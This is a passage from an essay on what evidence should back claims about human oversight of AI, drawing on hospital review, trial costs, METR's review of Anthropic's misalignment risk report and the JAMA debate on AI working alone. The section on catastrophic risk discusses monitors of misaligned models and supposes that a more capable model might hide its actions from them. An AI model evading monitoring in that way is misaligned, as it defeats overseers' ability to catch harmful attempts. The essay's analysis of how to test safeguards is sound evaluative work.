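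They also say that when the evidence gives a range instead of a single value, the decision should be justified across the whole range. Suppose an AI makes a dangerous error in 1 of 400 outputs, and a hospital will accept harm in at most 1 of 1,000. Its reviewers then have to catch at least 60% of the errors. If a trial puts the catch rate between 45% and 75%, the harm rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 730 to 1 in 1,600, so the hospital can't rely on its reviewers alone. It could limit the AI to less dangerous cases, add another safeguard or run a larger trial.

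The main drawback is that someone has to decide whether the evidence fits the claim. A company could write a long, impressive validity case that avoids the weakest step in its argument. Mukundan and colleagues include independent review for this reason, but the reviewers need enough expertise and access to notice what is missing. Simply requiring a trial is cruder but easier to enforce, because a regulator can check whether it took place.

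### The case against trials as the standard

Trials of oversight can be expensive. The trial in the section on changing models needed about 73 reviewers per version to detect a drop in the catch rate from 60% to 50%. If 2% of outputs are wrong, each reviewer has to check 500 outputs to see ten errors. At two minutes per output and $150 an hour, the reviewers' time alone costs about $180,000 per version. A large AI company could easily pay this for every release, but a small hospital couldn't. If only large companies can afford such trials, requiring them could also drive smaller competitors out of the market.

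Waiting for a trial can also harm patients, who may go a year without a tool that would have helped them. By the time researchers publish the results, the provider may have withdrawn the model.

A deeper objection is that some human work with AI is too varied for a significance test to be useful. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be relevant to misuse. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, were randomly assigned to use either ChatGPT o1 and the internet or the internet alone. Their task was to put a gene into harmless bacteria and get them to produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed it, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at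 least this large in either direction would occur about half the time.

The researchers concluded that seeking statistical power or formal hypothesis tests makes no sense for studies of this kind, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They recommend instead recording in detail what happens at each stage. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A pass rate would not reveal that problem, which a developer could act on immediately.

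Their conclusion goes further than their evidence. Differences between people are a reason to use more participants, and random assignment is meant to keep those differences from biasing the comparison. A ten-person pilot can show that it was too small, but not that larger studies are pointless. The study also measured what people could do with AI, not how well they oversaw it. Scoring whether a reviewer rejected a planted error is much easier than scoring laboratory skill. Their advice is still useful for designing trials. Researchers could split oversight into noticing a problem, working out its cause and stopping the system, and have everyone attempt each stage even if they failed the one before. That would help them explain a low catch rate.

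*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raises a political objection. It warns that holding regulation to too high a standard of evidence can lead governments to neglect some risks, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay action. If a government had to wait for trials before regulating AI, companies could postpone the rules by not running trials.

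This is a strong argument against requiring trials before a government may act, but a weak one against requiring them from a company that wants credit for its safeguards. While the evidence is missing, the first requirement leaves the public at risk, whereas the second makes the company limit its system or protect people in some other way. For example, a regulator worried about an AI agent that can delete hospital records could restrict it today, and lift the restriction if the company later shows that its overseers stop dangerous deletions.

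### "A doctor reviews every output"

Read literally, this claim describes a procedure, and the hospital can support it without a trial, using records of who opened each output, for how long and what they changed. But most people who hear the claim will take it to mean that the doctor catches the AI's errors, and those records can't show that.

Suppose three hospitals each report that their doctors reject 3% of the AI's outputs:

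| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are wrong | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 30% | 3% |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Outputs rejected | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Errors that get through, per 10,000 outputs | 0 | 700 | 970 |

The doctors at hospital A are perfect, while those at hospital C might as well reject outputs at random. The rejection rate is the same because it combines three unknown quantities:

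share rejected = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false rejection rate. Many combinations of the three give 3%, and collecting another million records would only confirm the 3%. Mukundan and colleagues make the general point that when two explanations predict exactly the same observations, more observations of the same kind can't show which is true.

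The hospital can solve this problem with an audit, in which independent experts recheck a random sample of outputs without knowing what the doctor decided. The sample has to include both approved and rejected outputs. About 7% of approved outputs are wrong at hospital B and 10% at hospital C, a difference that a small audit could easily miss. The rejected outputs make the hospitals easier to tell apart, because all of these outputs are wrong at hospital B but only a tenth are wrong at hospital C.

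The audit also shows what the doctor's review adds to the AI. The AI's original answer is on record for each case, so the experts can compare it with the doctor's final decision and count how many errors the doctor corrected and how many the doctor introduced. A hospital that wants to claim its doctors do better with the AI than without it needs a trial that compares them with doctors who don't have the AI.

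### "This warning raises the catch rate"

A trial is the right standard for this claim because the claim is that the warning causes an improvement, the outcome is easy to count, and researchers can plant enough errors to get an answer within weeks. Comparing catch rates before and after the company introduces the warning would be cheaper, but any change could also be due to reviewers gaining experience or the provider updating the model over the same period.

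Mukundan and colleagues similarly say that a forecast can be useful even if no one knows what causes what, but that a claim about an intervention's effect requires causal evidence.

The objections to trials are weaker here. If the warning doubles the catch rate for a common kind of error, a modest trial will detect the improvement, and the company can randomize the warning during normal work instead of paying outside reviewers. It should still run a small descriptive study first, because watching five people use the warning could show that nobody understands it and save the cost of a trial.

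A claim about oversight shouldn't go beyond what the trial showed. A vendor could fairly cite the cues trial by Qazi and colleagues as evidence that the cues improved physicians' average scores on written cases, but not as evidence that they raised the catch rate. Anyone who makes a claim about a catch rate should also report the false rejection rate.

Not every change to a screen needs a trial. If a warning's text is too small to read, the company should enlarge it immediately. The company needs a trial only if it wants a regulator or customer to accept that the change made the system safer by some amount.

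### "Human monitoring keeps catastrophic risk low"

No trial can test the whole claim that oversight makes AI safe, because that would require waiting for catastrophes in a control group. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) is the best recent example of how to assess it. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on goals their developers don't intend.

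METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

"The risk is low" and "monitoring keeps the risk low" are therefore separate claims, and METR's judgment supports only the first. The difference becomes important as models improve. In a simplified calculation:

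risk = chance of a harmful attempt × chance that the model is capable of it × chance that monitoring misses it

Suppose, for illustration, that these are 1%, 1% and 50%. The risk is 1 in 20,000, even though monitoring misses half of the attempts. If a new model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 1 in 400. Monitoring would then have to miss only 1% of attempts to bring the risk back to 1 in 20,000. To support a miss rate that low, the company would need to catch every one of about 300 varied planted attempts. Even then, a more capable model might hide its actions better than the testers hid theirs.

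Calling the monitoring "human" can also mislead. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for security incidents, an automated scan selected some for closer review, and Claude reviewed them. Suppose an automated filter flags 80% of dangerous actions and people recognize 90% of those it flags. The combined catch rate is 72%, but a trial of the human reviewers alone would measure 90%. The company has to test the filter and the reviewers together, using attempts planted before the filter.

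Under a validity case, Anthropic could therefore claim only that the risk from its models was probably low in July 2026, mainly because of what the models couldn't do. That claim would expire when a substantially more capable model arrived. To credit monitoring for the low risk, the company would need results from planted attempts, a search for incidents that monitoring missed, and outside reviewers with access to its unpublished evidence. Such access mattered in METR's review, where the withheld examples changed METR's opinion of the monitoring.

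The warning about postponing regulation applies most strongly to this kind of claim. If a government waits for proof that monitoring fails, the proof might be a catastrophe. It therefore has reason to require safeguards while the evidence is weak, without treating any one of them as sufficient.

### What if the AI does better alone?

Green doubts that people can oversee algorithms reliably, but doesn't want governments to leave decisions to the algorithms. An argument in the medical journal *JAMA* goes further than his doubts and suggests that oversight may make decisions worse. In August 2026, Emanuel and colleagues argued there that AI alone will probably come to provide better care than physicians working with AI on five kinds of task: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease.

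epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of the article, sets out the evidence. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that working together improved results when people outperformed the AI, but made them worse when the AI was better. In the diagnostic trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who used it. In 159 simulated consultations, a Google system prescribed appropriate treatment 90% of the time, compared with 37% for primary care physicians. Emanuel and colleagues expect AI to work without supervision in some clinical settings by 2030. They make an exception for radiology, where they think collaboration still works best.

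The reasoning is sound but limited. If an AI is right more often than the doctor, and the doctor can't tell which of its answers are wrong, overriding it will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. The models behind these figures are also out of date, and newer ones would probably do better.

But nearly all the data come from written cases and simulations. In a written case, someone has already collected the relevant facts, whereas an AI working alone would have to get them from a patient who may be frightened or confused. According to epocrates, two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. Both points are reasons to test the argument on real patients before acting on it, though neither refutes it.

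Average accuracy also leaves out how serious the errors are. In this invented example, 10,000 patients receive care from an AI alone or from a doctor who oversees the same AI:

| | AI alone | AI with a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 480 | 695 |
| Severe errors | 20 | 5 |
| All errors | 500 | 700 |

The doctor raises the overall error rate, adding 215 ordinary errors while preventing 15 severe ones. The doctor is still worth having if a severe error is more than about 14 times as bad as an ordinary one. A trial would need about 2,200 patients per group to detect the difference in all errors and about 8,700 to detect the difference in severe ones. A hospital could therefore run a well-designed trial that is large enough to detect only the first difference, and conclude that doctors just add errors without learning that they prevent severe ones.

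Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight. At the first and least demanding level, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. At the second, the person detects the AI's errors. At the third and most demanding, the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The *JAMA* argument is mainly about the third level. A doctor who fails at it might still be needed at the first, for example when the system goes down or a patient has a condition the AI can't handle.

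If Emanuel and colleagues are right, a hospital can no longer assume without evidence that having a doctor review the AI's work is the cautious choice. Removing the doctor also requires evidence. The most useful trial would randomly assign patients to a doctor alone, a doctor with AI, or AI alone, starting with low-risk tasks such as adjusting the dose of a common blood pressure drug. It would have to count severe errors separately and run long enough to include cases where the AI fails.

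There are also reasons other than accuracy to keep a person involved. epocrates notes that rules on liability assume a supervising human, so without one, someone would have to decide who is responsible for an AI's mistakes. Green points out that individual justice sometimes requires human judgment about ethics and context. A patient or defendant might reasonably want a person to be responsible for the decision, even if that person makes slightly more mistakes than an AI would. A trial can measure how many more, but not whether having a person responsible is worth the extra mistakes.
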